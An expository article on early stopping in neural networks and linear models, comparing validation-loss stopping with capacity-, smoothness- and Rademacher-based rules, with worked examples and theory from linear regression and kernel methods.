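# Early stopping and overfitting: can a capacity or smoothness measure choose the stopping point better than validation loss?

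## Overfitting, and the two ways to decide when to stop

Early stopping means ending the training of a neural network, or any other model that learns through many small corrections, before it fits its training data as closely as it could. This is done to prevent overfitting, in which performance on the training data keeps improving while performance on new data gets worse. Most practitioners decide when to stop by keeping some data out of training and checking how well the model does on them. The alternative is to measure a property of the network itself, such as its capacity (how much it has become able to fit) or its smoothness (how gradually its output changes between similar inputs). Both ideas are decades old. When Lutz Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared fourteen validation-based rules in the 1990s, Changfeng Wang and colleagues had already computed a stopping point from complexity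 considerations alone, for the limited case of networks in which only the output weights are trained.

### Epochs, losses and three piles of data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A classifier takes an input, say an image of a handwritten digit, and returns a probability for each possible class. Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example $i$, the average cross-entropy over $N$ examples is

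$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i .$$

An example adds 0.11 to the summed loss if the model gives its correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. One confident mistake therefore adds as much as about forty good predictions, so a few badly misjudged examples can raise the average loss while accuracy holds steady.

Computing the loss on the whole dataset for every weight update would take too long, so the optimizer draws a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short step that way. It then repeats this with a new batch. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, such as the end of an epoch.

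Practitioners split their data three ways. Prechelt used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. Practitioners use only the training set to update the weights. They use the validation set to make decisions such as when to stop, and the validation loss is the average loss on that set. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the test error, which is the error on data that played no part in training or in choosing the stopping point.

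A separate test set is needed even when there is a validation set. If someone picks the best of 200 checkpoints by validation loss, the winner is partly the checkpoint that happened to suit those particular examples, so its validation loss makes it look better than it is. Choosing by test loss would create the same problem with the test set. According to *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a test set that guides training becomes an implicit part of it, and successive models progressively overfit it.

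### The textbook picture

In the standard diagram of overfitting, training loss falls throughout training, while validation loss falls at first, flattens, and then rises. Real runs sometimes look like this. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) reproduces the curves of a network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, in which validation loss traces a lopsided U while training loss keeps falling.

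Prechelt's explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that the main source of error changes during training. At first, most of the error comes from the network having learned very little. As the weights grow in size and variety, the network can fit the data more closely, including random quirks of the training sample, and the error from fitting those quirks grows. Early stopping aims to end training when this second source of error starts to dominate.

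Wrong labels make the effect easy to see. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST after replacing 40% of the training labels with incorrect ones. After five epochs the network gave the true digit for about 96% of the mislabeled training images, in effect overruling its teacher, and its best test accuracy, at around the same time, averaged 96.5%. By epoch 200 it reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had dropped to 65.9%. With clean labels, the same network peaked at 98.6% and finished at 98.5%, so early stopping had next to nothing to save. How much a stopping rule matters depends heavily on how much noise there is to fit. (There are also runs in which test error rises and then falls a second time, which makes trouble for the whole picture.)

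### The standard procedure, and its two jobs

If validation loss really traced a smooth U, one could stop at the first rise. It doesn't. Prechelt shows the curve of a small network on a glass-classification task with 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in at about epoch 400. The lowest point comes at epoch 205, long after the first deep dip at epoch 45. The usual remedy is to tolerate a fixed number of disappointing checks, the patience, before giving up:

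1. Set aside a validation set, and fix a maximum number of epochs and a patience.
2. After each epoch, compute the validation loss.
3. If it is lower than every earlier value, save a checkpoint and reset the counter to zero.
4. If not, add one to the counter. When the counter reaches the patience, end the run.
5. Restore the saved checkpoint and measure its test error.

If the patience is 20 and validation loss is lowest at epoch 37, the run ends after epoch 57 and the user keeps the weights from epoch 37. Some versions also count an improvement only if it exceeds a minimum size. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), for example, sets this minimum as a fraction of the validation loss after 50 preliminary iterations, so that the rule does not depend on the loss's units.

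Another variant uses a validation set to find the stopping epoch, then trains from scratch on all the data, including the held-out examples, for the same number of epochs. *Optimization Variance* (2021) points out that the right stopping epoch for the smaller dataset may not be right for the larger one.

Early stopping both ends the training run and chooses a checkpoint. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles by comparing two protocols on the same training runs. Under post-hoc selection, training continues to the last planned epoch, and the validation signal only ranks the finished checkpoints. Under patience-based early stopping, the same signal also determines when training ends, and therefore which checkpoints exist. A noisy signal can rank checkpoints well enough and still end the run during a temporary decline in validation performance, before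 the best checkpoint is reached. Raising the patience makes this less likely but takes more computation. If the patience equals the planned length of the run, early stopping becomes post-hoc selection.

### Watching the network instead

The main reason to look for an alternative to validation loss is that it requires held-out data. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that a small validation set gives a noisy estimate that can mislead the stopping decision, while a large one leaves the network fewer examples to learn from. The noise shrinks slowly as the set grows. A validation set of 1,000 examples measures a true accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point, and reducing that to a tenth of a point takes 100,000 examples. Comparing checkpoints from one run is more reliable than these figures suggest, because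 the checkpoints are evaluated on the same examples and so share much of the error. Cross-validation rotates the held-out portion so that every example gets used, but Nguyen and Mücke (2026) note in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* that it requires retraining the model many times, in the extreme case once for every example in the dataset.

A capacity measure is a number for how much a model can fit, or how complex its learned function is. The number of weights can't help choose a stopping point because it stays the same throughout training. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, use a better idea from statistics and measure how much a network's predictions follow its labels. For a task with yes-or-no labels, they flip a few labels, retrain the network, and record how much the predictions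 for those examples move toward the flipped values. They repeat this until they have flipped every example's label, then add up the responses. A model that ignores its labels scores zero, and one that reproduces every label it receives, right or wrong, scores the number of examples.

That is close to a direct measurement of the ability to memorize, but it requires too much retraining to monitor every epoch. Stopping rules use proxies that take less computation, many of them calculated from the weights. The intuition is that a network starts with small weights and behaves almost like a linear function, and can represent more complicated functions as the weights grow.

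A smoothness measure is a number for how strongly a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. For an image classifier, it can be computed by altering a photograph's pixels by an amount nobody would notice, measuring how far the predicted probabilities move, and averaging over many photographs. This number might be expected to track overfitting, because a network that has fitted a wrong label on one image must give that image one answer and the similar images around it another, so its output has to change sharply over a short distance. The argument is not conclusive, because the real boundary between two classes can be sharp too, and a network that learns it will also become less smooth.

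Capacity and smoothness measures both let the network train on every labeled example, and neither depends on which examples happen to be held out for validation. But they are less direct than validation loss. For a given network, validation loss is a noisy estimate of the loss on new data, and it is unbiased if the validation data are representative. A capacity of 40 or a sensitivity of 0.3 is not an estimate of loss, so using either one requires a separate rule for when to stop.

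(Capacity and smoothness are not the only signals that do without held-out data, either. Mahsereci and colleagues stop when the gradients, the slopes that the optimizer follows, become so small that sampling noise alone could account for them. Nguyen and Mücke stop when a smoothed version of the training error has fallen to the level that noise in the data would produce.)

### Balance, plateau and peak

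Researchers have supplied the link in three ways. A balance rule treats capacity as a cost and stops where training loss plus a capacity penalty is smallest, that is, at the epoch $t$ that minimizes

$$L_{\text{train}}(t) + \lambda\, C(t),$$

where $C$ is the capacity measure and $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of capacity. Training is worth continuing only while it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The rule of Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, has this form: it minimizes the sum of a term based on weighted training error, which falls, and a complexity term that grows in proportion to training time.

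A plateau rule ends training when a measure stops growing or crosses a set value. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) measure the structure formed by a network's strong and weak connections, and end training when this measure has not increased for a chosen number of epochs. This is the patience procedure with their measure in place of validation loss.

A peak rule stops training when a measure reaches its maximum. Baygorrea and Gomes use the average "statistical complexity" of the network's predictions, which multiplies a prediction's uncertainty by its distance from an even spread over the classes. The product is zero when a prediction is evenly spread and zero when it is completely certain, so it rises and then falls as training proceeds. It describes the shape of the predictions and is a capacity measure only in a loose sense. It also has to peak in any network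 whose predictions go from evenly spread to certain, whether or not the network overfits.

These are different proposals, and they don't even agree on whether growing capacity is good news. Under a balance rule, growth is a price to pay for a better fit. Under a plateau rule it is a sign of progress, and training should continue for as long as it lasts. Some invented figures show how far apart the rules can land on a single run:

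| Epoch | Training loss | Capacity | Loss + 0.1 × capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 7 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 10 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 9 | 1.30 |

The balance rule picks epoch 3 and the peak rule picks epoch 6. A plateau rule with a patience of two ends the run at epoch 8, and a rule that stops once capacity passes 8 ends it at epoch 5. Halving the weight on capacity from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the balance rule from epoch 3 to epoch 8. So a finding that capacity predicts the right stopping point means little unless we know which rule produced it, who set the weight, threshold or patience, and on what data. If those settings were tuned on held-out examples, the method still depends on a validation set.

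The distinction between choosing a checkpoint and saving training time also applies to these rules. With the peak rule, nobody can tell that the measure has peaked until it has fallen. Baygorrea and Gomes trained for a fixed number of epochs and located the maximum afterwards, so their rule, as they tested it, chooses a checkpoint but saves no training time.

### The selection gap

To compare rules one needs a common yardstick, and the natural one is the selection gap: how much worse the chosen checkpoint does on test data than the best checkpoint of the same run. Apicella and colleagues express it as a fraction,

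$$\Delta = \frac{m^{*} - m}{m^{*}},$$

where $m$ is the test score of the chosen checkpoint and $m^{*}$ is the highest test score anywhere in the full run. Baygorrea and Gomes report the plain difference in accuracy instead. In their runs with 40% wrong labels, keeping the last checkpoint instead of the best one cost 30.6 percentage points, or a relative gap of 0.32.

Apicella and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy on 26 tabular datasets and judged them by macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal importance. When they used validation macro-F1 to rank the checkpoints of complete runs, the gap stayed within 17% in 95% of cases. When they also used it to end the runs, with a patience of 20, the gap stayed within 43% in 95% of cases. The runs and the signal were identical, so the extra loss came from stopping too soon.

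The best test score in a run is known only in hindsight, and it is partly luck because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements. Even an excellent stopping rule will therefore usually pick a checkpoint that scores slightly lower. The best score also depends on the length of the run, since a longer run might have contained a better checkpoint.

A more serious limitation of the gap, when comparing validation loss with its alternatives, is that it only compares checkpoints within one run. A rule that needs no validation set can train on more data, which may improve every checkpoint, including the one it chooses. The gap does not measure this improvement. Rieck and colleagues left the validation examples out of training in their main comparison, even for their own rule, which did not need them. This made the comparison fair but removed the main practical reason to use such a rule. A full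 comparison has to report both the gap and the test error of the network each method finally produces.

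## Theory: stopping time as a limit on capacity in linear models

For linear regression, a few lines of algebra give the test error as a function of training time and show exactly how capacity enters the choice of a stopping point. Nobody can write down such a formula for deep networks. Most capacity-based stopping rules backed by theorems come from linear regression or from kernel models, which obey the same equations.

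### The error in a single direction

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies linear regression on $n$ training examples. Each example has a list of numerical features and a label that equals a weighted sum of those features plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The model is also a weighted sum of the features, and gradient descent adjusts its weights, starting from zero, to lower the mean squared error on the training data. The paper lets the step size shrink towards zero. In this limit, called gradient flow, a continuous time $t$ (the number of steps multiplied by the step size) replaces the step count.

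Features usually overlap, as a house's floor area and its number of rooms do, so changing one weight changes the best value of another. A change of coordinates removes the problem. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row per example. The eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ are directions in feature space along which the training inputs are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $s$ of each direction is the mean squared size of the inputs along it. In these coordinates the loss splits into one term per direction, and each weight $b$ moves independently of the others:

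$$\frac{db}{dt} = s\,(\hat b - b), \qquad b(t) = \left(1 - e^{-st}\right)\hat b .$$

Here $\hat b$ is the value that minimizes the training loss, and the weight approaches it as training continues. At time $t$ the weight has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-st}$ of the distance from its starting value to $\hat b$. A direction with $s = 1$ is 95% fitted at $t = 3$, and one with $s = 0.1$ reaches 95% at $t = 30$.

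The trouble is that $\hat b$ is partly noise. It equals the true weight $b_*$ plus a random error of variance $\sigma^2/(ns)$. Averaged over the noise, the squared error that this direction adds to the predictions is

$$s\,b_*^2\,e^{-2st} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - e^{-st}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is signal that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with time. The second is noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. (This is the error at the training inputs, measured against the true values and not against the noisy labels.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop:

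$$t_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(1 + \text{SNR}\right), \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{n\,s\,b_*^2}{\sigma^2} .$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal in a direction with the noise in that direction. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) uses exact solutions of linear models of this kind. Since the logarithm is finite whenever there is any noise, training a single direction to convergence is never the best choice. This does not establish how much the extra training increases the error.

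### Two directions, one clock

Suppose there are 100 examples and the noise variance is 4, so the noise term $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.04. Of the two directions, the strong one has $s = 1$ and a true weight of 1, and the weak one has $s = 0.1$ and a true weight of 0.1.

In the strong direction the SNR is 25, so the best time is $\ln 26 \approx 3.3$. In the weak direction the SNR is only 0.025, so the best time is $10 \ln 1.025 \approx 0.25$. But there is only one clock, and stopping it stops both directions:

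| Time $t$ | Signal not yet learned | Noise fitted | Total error | Degrees of freedom | Expected training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.001 | 0.000 | 1.001 | 0.00 | 5.001 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.016 | 0.152 | 0.73 | 4.094 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 1.05 | 3.967 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 1.21 | 3.945 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 1.39 | 3.935 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 1.63 | 3.926 |
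| 20 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 1.86 | 3.921 |
| ∞ | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 2.00 | 3.920 |

Total error is lowest near $t = 3$, at about 0.042, and nearly doubles to 0.080 by convergence. Stopping each direction at its own best time would give 0.039, so using a single stopping time adds little error here. Nearly all the increase after $t = 3$ comes from the weak direction, which has almost no signal and ends up contributing as much noise as the strong one.

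The improvement is large in relative terms but hard to see on validation data. Validation labels are also noisy, so the validation loss would be about 4.042 at the best time and 4.080 at convergence. With 100 validation examples drawn like the training data, the difference between the two measured losses has a standard deviation of about 0.06, even though both models are evaluated on the same examples. That is larger than the gap of 0.038 between the expected losses, so a method that doesn't need validation data could do better here.

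### Capacity only grows

The table's fifth column is a capacity measure. The effective degrees of freedom of the model at time $t$ are the sum of the fitted fractions:

$$\text{df}(t) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-s_i t}\right).$$

$\text{df}(t)$ is the linear version of what Zhou and Landsittel measure by flipping labels and retraining. Raising one training label by a small amount raises the model's prediction for that example by some fraction of that amount, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the sum of these fractions over all the training examples. In a linear model, it can be computed directly from the eigenvalues, without retraining. It ranges from zero to the number of directions.

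Every term in the sum increases with time, so the degrees of freedom never peak, and a peak rule based on them would never stop training. The length of the weight vector never peaks either, since each weight moves steadily from zero towards $\hat b$. In a linear model that length also measures smoothness, because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A peak rule therefore can't choose a stopping point from either capacity or smoothness, at least when the weights start at zero.

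A plateau rule does stop training, but late. If it stops once the degrees of freedom grow by less than 1% of their final value per unit of time, training in the example runs to $t \approx 16$, where the error is 0.066. The rule stops late because capacity levels off only when the model has finished fitting the weak directions, and fitting those directions raised the error.

A more basic objection applies to any rule that uses only the degrees of freedom, because they depend on the inputs and the training time but not on the labels. If the true weight in the weak direction were 1 instead of 0.1, the degrees of freedom would follow the same curve, but the SNR in that direction would be 2.5. The best stopping time would then be about 12.5, with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.096 at $t = 3$. No threshold on the degrees of freedom can be right for both tasks. A stopping rule also has to account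 for how much signal there is, and a balance rule does this through the training loss.

### Stopping as a penalty on the weights

The usual way to limit the capacity of a linear model is ridge regression, which trains to convergence but adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the mean squared error, where $\lVert\beta\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Ridge fits a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of each direction. If $\lambda = 1/t$, this fraction becomes $st/(1+st)$. It is close to $1 - e^{-st}$, the fraction fitted by stopping at time $t$, when $st$ is small, and both approach 1 when $st$ is large. Stopping at time $t$ is therefore roughly the same as using a ridge penalty of $1/t$, so training longer corresponds to a weaker penalty.

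Ali and colleagues show that, at every $t$, the error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times the error of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$, whatever the features and the true weights. When both methods are tuned optimally and the error is averaged over signals that favor no particular direction, gradient flow has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge. The ratios were smaller in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, where the largest along the path was 1.2164 and the ratio between the two lowest errors was 1.0036.

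The condition that the signal favors no particular direction matters. In the two-direction example, where nearly all the signal lies in the strong direction, ridge reaches its lowest error, 0.052, at $\lambda \approx 0.10$, while stopped gradient flow reaches 0.042. The difference comes from the penalty. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow at time $t$ solves a penalized regression in which each direction has its own penalty, $s/(e^{st} - 1)$. At $t = 3$ this is 0.05 for the strong direction and 0.29 for the weak one, whereas ridge with $\lambda = 1/3$ applies 0.33 to both. Early stopping therefore favors the directions in which the inputs vary a lot more strongly than ridge does. This helps if the signal lies in those directions and hurts if it doesn't.

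The penalty also depends on the eigenvalues, and therefore on the training inputs. This dependence makes one of the standard capacity corrections fail, for reasons given in the last part of this section.

### Pricing capacity: the 1993 criterion

One can use the degrees of freedom to choose a stopping time by correcting the training loss. Fitting noise moves the predictions away from the truth and towards the training labels, so the training loss is lower than the loss on fresh labels at the same inputs, on average by $2\sigma^2\,\text{df}(t)/n$. Adding that amount to the training loss gives an estimate of the loss on fresh labels that is correct on average, and one can stop where this estimate is smallest.

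Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, arrived at this rule for networks that train only their output weights. They minimize

$$\text{training loss}(t) + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\left[1 - (1 - \epsilon s_i)^t\right],$$

where $t$ now counts steps of size $\epsilon$, and $(1-\epsilon s)^t$ is the step-by-step version of $e^{-st}$. The minimum is over network size as well as time. If training runs forever the sum becomes the number of weights, and the rule turns into Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models of different sizes.

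In the example, each degree of freedom adds 0.08 to the penalty. Between $t = 3$ and convergence, the expected training loss falls by 0.025 and the penalty rises by 0.063, so the rule correctly stops near $t = 3$. This is a balance rule, except that the noise variance and the number of examples determine its weight on capacity, so the weight needs no tuning.

This method requires knowing the noise variance, but in the example, being off by a factor of two does fairly little harm. If the user assumes a variance of 2 when the true value is 4, the minimum moves to $t \approx 7$, where the error is 0.050. If the user assumes 8, the minimum moves to $t \approx 2.2$, where the error is 0.046. Both errors are much lower than the error from training to convergence.

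A second weakness is that the criterion is right on average over datasets, but the user has only one dataset. For the weak direction alone, if the noise is Gaussian, it makes the apparent weight large enough in about a third of datasets that the criterion favors fitting some of it. This happens because the criterion estimates the true signal from the same noisy labels that the model is fitting.

Wang and colleagues also describe three phases of training. In the first, unlearned signal dominates and test error falls. In the second, unlearned signal and fitted noise are both on the order of $1/n$, and test error reaches its minimum. In the third, fitted noise dominates and test error rises to its value at convergence. The best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, as the formula for $t_{\text{best}}$ would suggest. In the example, multiplying the data by 100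 moves the strong direction's best time from 3.3 to 7.8.

They call the sum of the *squared* fitted fractions the effective size of the network, since multiplying it by $\sigma^2/n$ gives the noise that the network has fitted. In the example, the effective size at $t = 3$ is 0.97, so the stopped two-weight model fits about as much noise as a one-weight model trained to convergence.

Wang and Venkatesh, in *Temporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, extend the error formula to nonlinear models, such as networks that train all their layers, but only once the weights are near a single best solution, where the loss is approximately quadratic. They point out that overfitting does not require noisy labels. If the model can't represent the true function exactly, the part it misses acts like noise, and the error from fitting it grows in the same way. They also concede that their formulas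 contain quantities that are usually unknown, so the results "cannot be used directly in practical situations".

### Rademacher complexity

The later rules mostly use a different capacity measure, Rademacher complexity. To compute it for a class of functions, we replace each training label with a random $+1$ or $-1$ and find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many such labelings. A class that can match any random labels has high complexity, and good training performance within it is weak evidence of good performance on new data.

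Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, use it to stop the training of kernel models. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel model predicts by adding up the similarities between a new input and the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Gradient descent on such a model obeys the equations above, with the eigenvalues of the $n \times n$ table of similarities (divided by $n$) in the role of $s_i$. For the "local" version of Rademacher complexity, which counts only functions below a certain size, Raskutti and colleagues have an explicit formula in these eigenvalues. After some rearrangement, their rule is to stop just before

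$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \min(1,\, s_i t) \;>\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,t} .$$

The sum on the left approximates the degrees of freedom, since each term $\min(1, s_i t)$ is between one and two times the fitted fraction. So the left side is roughly the noise that the model has fitted. The right side shrinks at the same rate as the worst-case bound on the signal the model has yet to learn, assuming that the true function belongs to the kernel's class and has a norm (a measure of its roughness) of at most about 1. Training stops when the left side exceeds the right.

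The rule uses the labels only to estimate the noise variance. It relies on an assumption about the class where the 1993 criterion uses the training loss, so it stops at the same time whether the signal is strong or weak.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that the stopped model is minimax-optimal for several kinds of kernel, meaning that its worst-case error over the class shrinks with the number of examples as fast as any method's can. For functions with one derivative, the error shrinks like $(\sigma^2/n)^{2/3}$, so eight times as much data cuts it by a factor of four. They also prove that after the stopping time, the error is at least a quarter of the left-hand side above. Because that side keeps growing, training far past the stopping time is certain to hurt.

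Optimality in this sense does not determine the constant, which matters when the dataset is small. In the two-direction example, the rule stops at $t \approx 0.9$, where the error is 0.19, more than four times the minimum. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) restates the rule without the factor $4e^2$. With that version, the inequality above would allow training in the example to continue to $t = 12.5$, where the error is 0.060. Both versions have the same guarantee as the dataset grows, but their stopping times in this example differ by a factor of fourteen.

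Raskutti and colleagues tested their Rademacher rule in simulation by trying to recover a V-shaped function from 10 to 300 noisy samples, with 10,000 trials at each sample size. Above 50 samples, it had lower error than both of the rules they compared it with. One held out half the data and stopped at the first rise in validation loss. The other stopped at the first rise in Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which for this model equals the criterion of Wang and colleagues minus a constant.

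This is some evidence for capacity over validation, but the comparison favored the Rademacher rule. The validation rule gave up half the training data and stopped at the first rise in the validation curve, which is a crude way to use it. The Rademacher rule also used a kernel whose class contained the true function. Raskutti and colleagues say it is unclear how their rule would perform if that assumption failed, and that the other two rules might be more robust.

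A related approach, the "minimum discrepancy principle", stops training when the training loss falls to the noise level. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, proves that a rule based on this principle is minimax-optimal for several kernel classes, and it performed comparably to cross-validation in simulations on artificial data. The proof uses local Rademacher complexity, but the rule itself uses the training loss. In the two-direction example, the expected training loss reaches the noise variance of 4 at $t \approx 1.5$, which is rather early. With only 100 examples, the average squared noise also varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.57, so comparing the raw training loss with the noise variance would give erratic stopping times. Smoothing the training error first, as Nguyen and Mücke do, is one way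 to address this.

### A stopping time without any training

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, have the most recent rule of this family. It goes back to balancing capacity against the training loss. For a linear model with weight vector $a$, whose inputs have length at most $C$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $C\lVert a\rVert/\sqrt n$. The rule is to stop at the first minimum of

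$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\text{error}_i\right| + \frac{2C\lVert a\rVert}{\sqrt n} .$$

Gradient descent still minimizes the squared error. Only the stopping rule uses the absolute error (the "L1" of the title), because the corresponding bound for squared errors includes an upper limit on the error, which is hard to know in advance and tends to be pessimistic. The rule requires neither the noise variance nor a validation set.

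Since the training error in each direction decays at a known rate, Hoang and colleagues can solve for the stopping time numerically before training begins. Their approximate solution has the form $\frac{1}{s}\ln(\text{ratio})$, which closely resembles the formula for a single direction. The logarithm contains a quantity that behaves like a signal-to-noise ratio. They guarantee that the computed time never comes after the minimum of the bound, and under a further condition the two times are equal.

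They tried it first on two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points in 256 dimensions. The computed times were 27 gradient steps for 512 training points and 64 steps for 16,384, and in both cases the rule landed closer to the minimum of the test loss than the squared-error version did. They then turned to MNIST, where they trained a small network with four hidden layers of width 10, froze those layers, and treated the ten outputs of the last one as the inputs to a linear model, with 10,000 training images:

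| Task | Minimum of the bound | Minimum of test loss | Test loss at either | Test loss at convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 against 5 | step 357 | step 356 | 0.1166 | 0.1172 |
| 0 against 1 | step 415 | step 418 | 0.0582 | 0.0590 |

The agreement on the stopping step is remarkable but makes very little practical difference. Stopping at the best step lowers the test loss by about 0.5% in the first task and 1.4% in the second. The loss curves are so flat that even a cruder approximation, which put the stopping times at 400 and 508, gave test losses close to the best, at 0.1167 and 0.0586. Such small gains are expected with 1,000 examples per weight, because there is hardly any noise to fit.

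The rule gets worse where there is more to gain from stopping early. Hoang and colleagues report that it works better the more examples there are per feature. On heavy-tailed Pareto data with 256 features, it came within one step of the best stopping time when there were 16,384 examples (45 steps against 46), but with 512 examples it chose step zero. It fails in the same way when there are more features than examples, because the capacity term outgrows the improvement in fit almost immediately. The rule also covers only linear models with a single output number, so in a neural network it can time only the training of the last layer.

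Advani has a more general warning about bounds of this type: simple applications of Rademacher complexity predict the generalization of deep networks inaccurately. They are worst-case bounds over everything that a network of a given size could compute. The same analysis found that gradient descent gives large networks some protection against overtraining, so that making them very large did not harm their performance. (In some kernel models, stopping early never helps at all.)

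### When holding out data does not pay

All these rules exist to avoid setting aside data for validation. Shun-ichi Amari, Murata and colleagues calculated how much holding out data hurts performance when data is plentiful, first in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* and then at greater length in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997). They assume that the network can represent the true relationship exactly and that there are many more examples, $n$, than weights, $m$.

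A network trained on all the data to convergence then has an excess test loss of about $m/(2n)$ above the unavoidable minimum. If an oracle revealed the best stopping time for each run, the excess would be $(m - \tfrac12)/(2n)$. Perfect early stopping therefore lowers the excess by the equivalent of half a weight, which is half a percent in a network with 100 weights.

When data is plentiful and the model has many weights, stopping early usually gains little or nothing, for a geometric reason. Training follows a path through the space of weights to the point with the lowest training loss. That point lies in a random direction from the true weights, at a distance that is tiny compared with the length of the path. Half the time, the path approaches its end point from the side facing away from the true weights, so it is never closer to them than at the end. The other half of the time it does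 pass closer, but in a space with many dimensions it nearly always arrives at close to a right angle to the line between the end point and the true weights, so the improvement is tiny.

The two-direction example behaves the same way. Stopping at the right time cuts the error almost in half with 100 examples, by 14% with 10,000, and by 0.2% with a million. More data raises the SNR in every direction until even the weak direction is worth fitting completely.

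Holding out data, on the other hand, increases the excess loss by a proportion that doesn't vanish with more data. Amari and colleagues find that the best share to hold out is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, where $m$ is the number of weights, or 7% for 100 weights. Even with this split, the excess loss is about $1 + \sqrt{2/m}$ times that of a network trained on all the data without early stopping, which is 14% higher for 100 weights.

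They checked this on small networks with 108 weights, averaging 128 to 256 trials for each setting. With more than about 30 examples per weight, training on all the examples to convergence gave the lowest test error, and the stopped networks did better the smaller the held-out share was. Below 30 examples per weight, stopping by validation loss improved the networks considerably. In that range, the starting point is no longer far away compared with the distance between the end point and the truth, so the path usually passes close to the truth before moving towards the end point.

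So validation loss is a poor choice only where early stopping itself barely helps. A capacity rule would avoid holding out data in that range, but so would training to convergence. Amari and colleagues remark that real datasets are often too small to fall in that range. They also warn that when there are about as few examples as weights, a single split wastes scarce data, and they recommend methods such as rotating the held-out portion or penalizing the weights.

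### Two shortcuts to leave-one-out validation

When there are few examples per weight, a validation estimate should ideally give up almost no data, as in leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of the $n$ examples, this method trains the model on all the others for $k$ steps and computes the squared error on the one left out, then averages the $n$ errors. Repeating this for every $k$ gives a validation curve, and the stopping point is its minimum.

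Generalized cross-validation is the classic shortcut around these $n$ training runs, and it is a pure capacity correction. It takes the training loss of a single run and divides it by a factor that depends on the degrees of freedom:

$$\text{GCV}(k) = \frac{\text{training loss}(k)}{\left(1 - \text{df}(k)/n\right)^2} .$$

The formula multiplies the training loss by four when a model has used half of its possible degrees of freedom. Unlike the 1993 criterion, it does not require the noise variance. It is known to work for ridge regression, even with more features than examples. One would also expect it to work for early stopping, which closely resembles ridge regression.

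*Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that generalized cross-validation converges to the wrong value at almost every stopping time in a simple linear model with Gaussian features, where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. The failure is worst when there are more features than examples. In the paper's simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the estimate moves far from the true error as training continues, while leave-one-out cross-validation stays accurate throughout training.

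Ridge and gradient descent differ because the shortcut relies on the penalty staying the same when an example is removed and put back. Suppose that someone removes an example, refits the ridge model, and then puts the example back with the refitted model's own prediction as its label. The solution does not change, because the added example has zero error and the penalty is the same as before. A little algebra then recovers every leave-one-out prediction from a single fit. With gradient descent, the implied penalty depends on the training inputs, so putting the example back changes the penalty. Patil and colleagues show that the method can still be made to work, but the replacement label has to change at every step of training to match what the model without that example would have predicted at that step.

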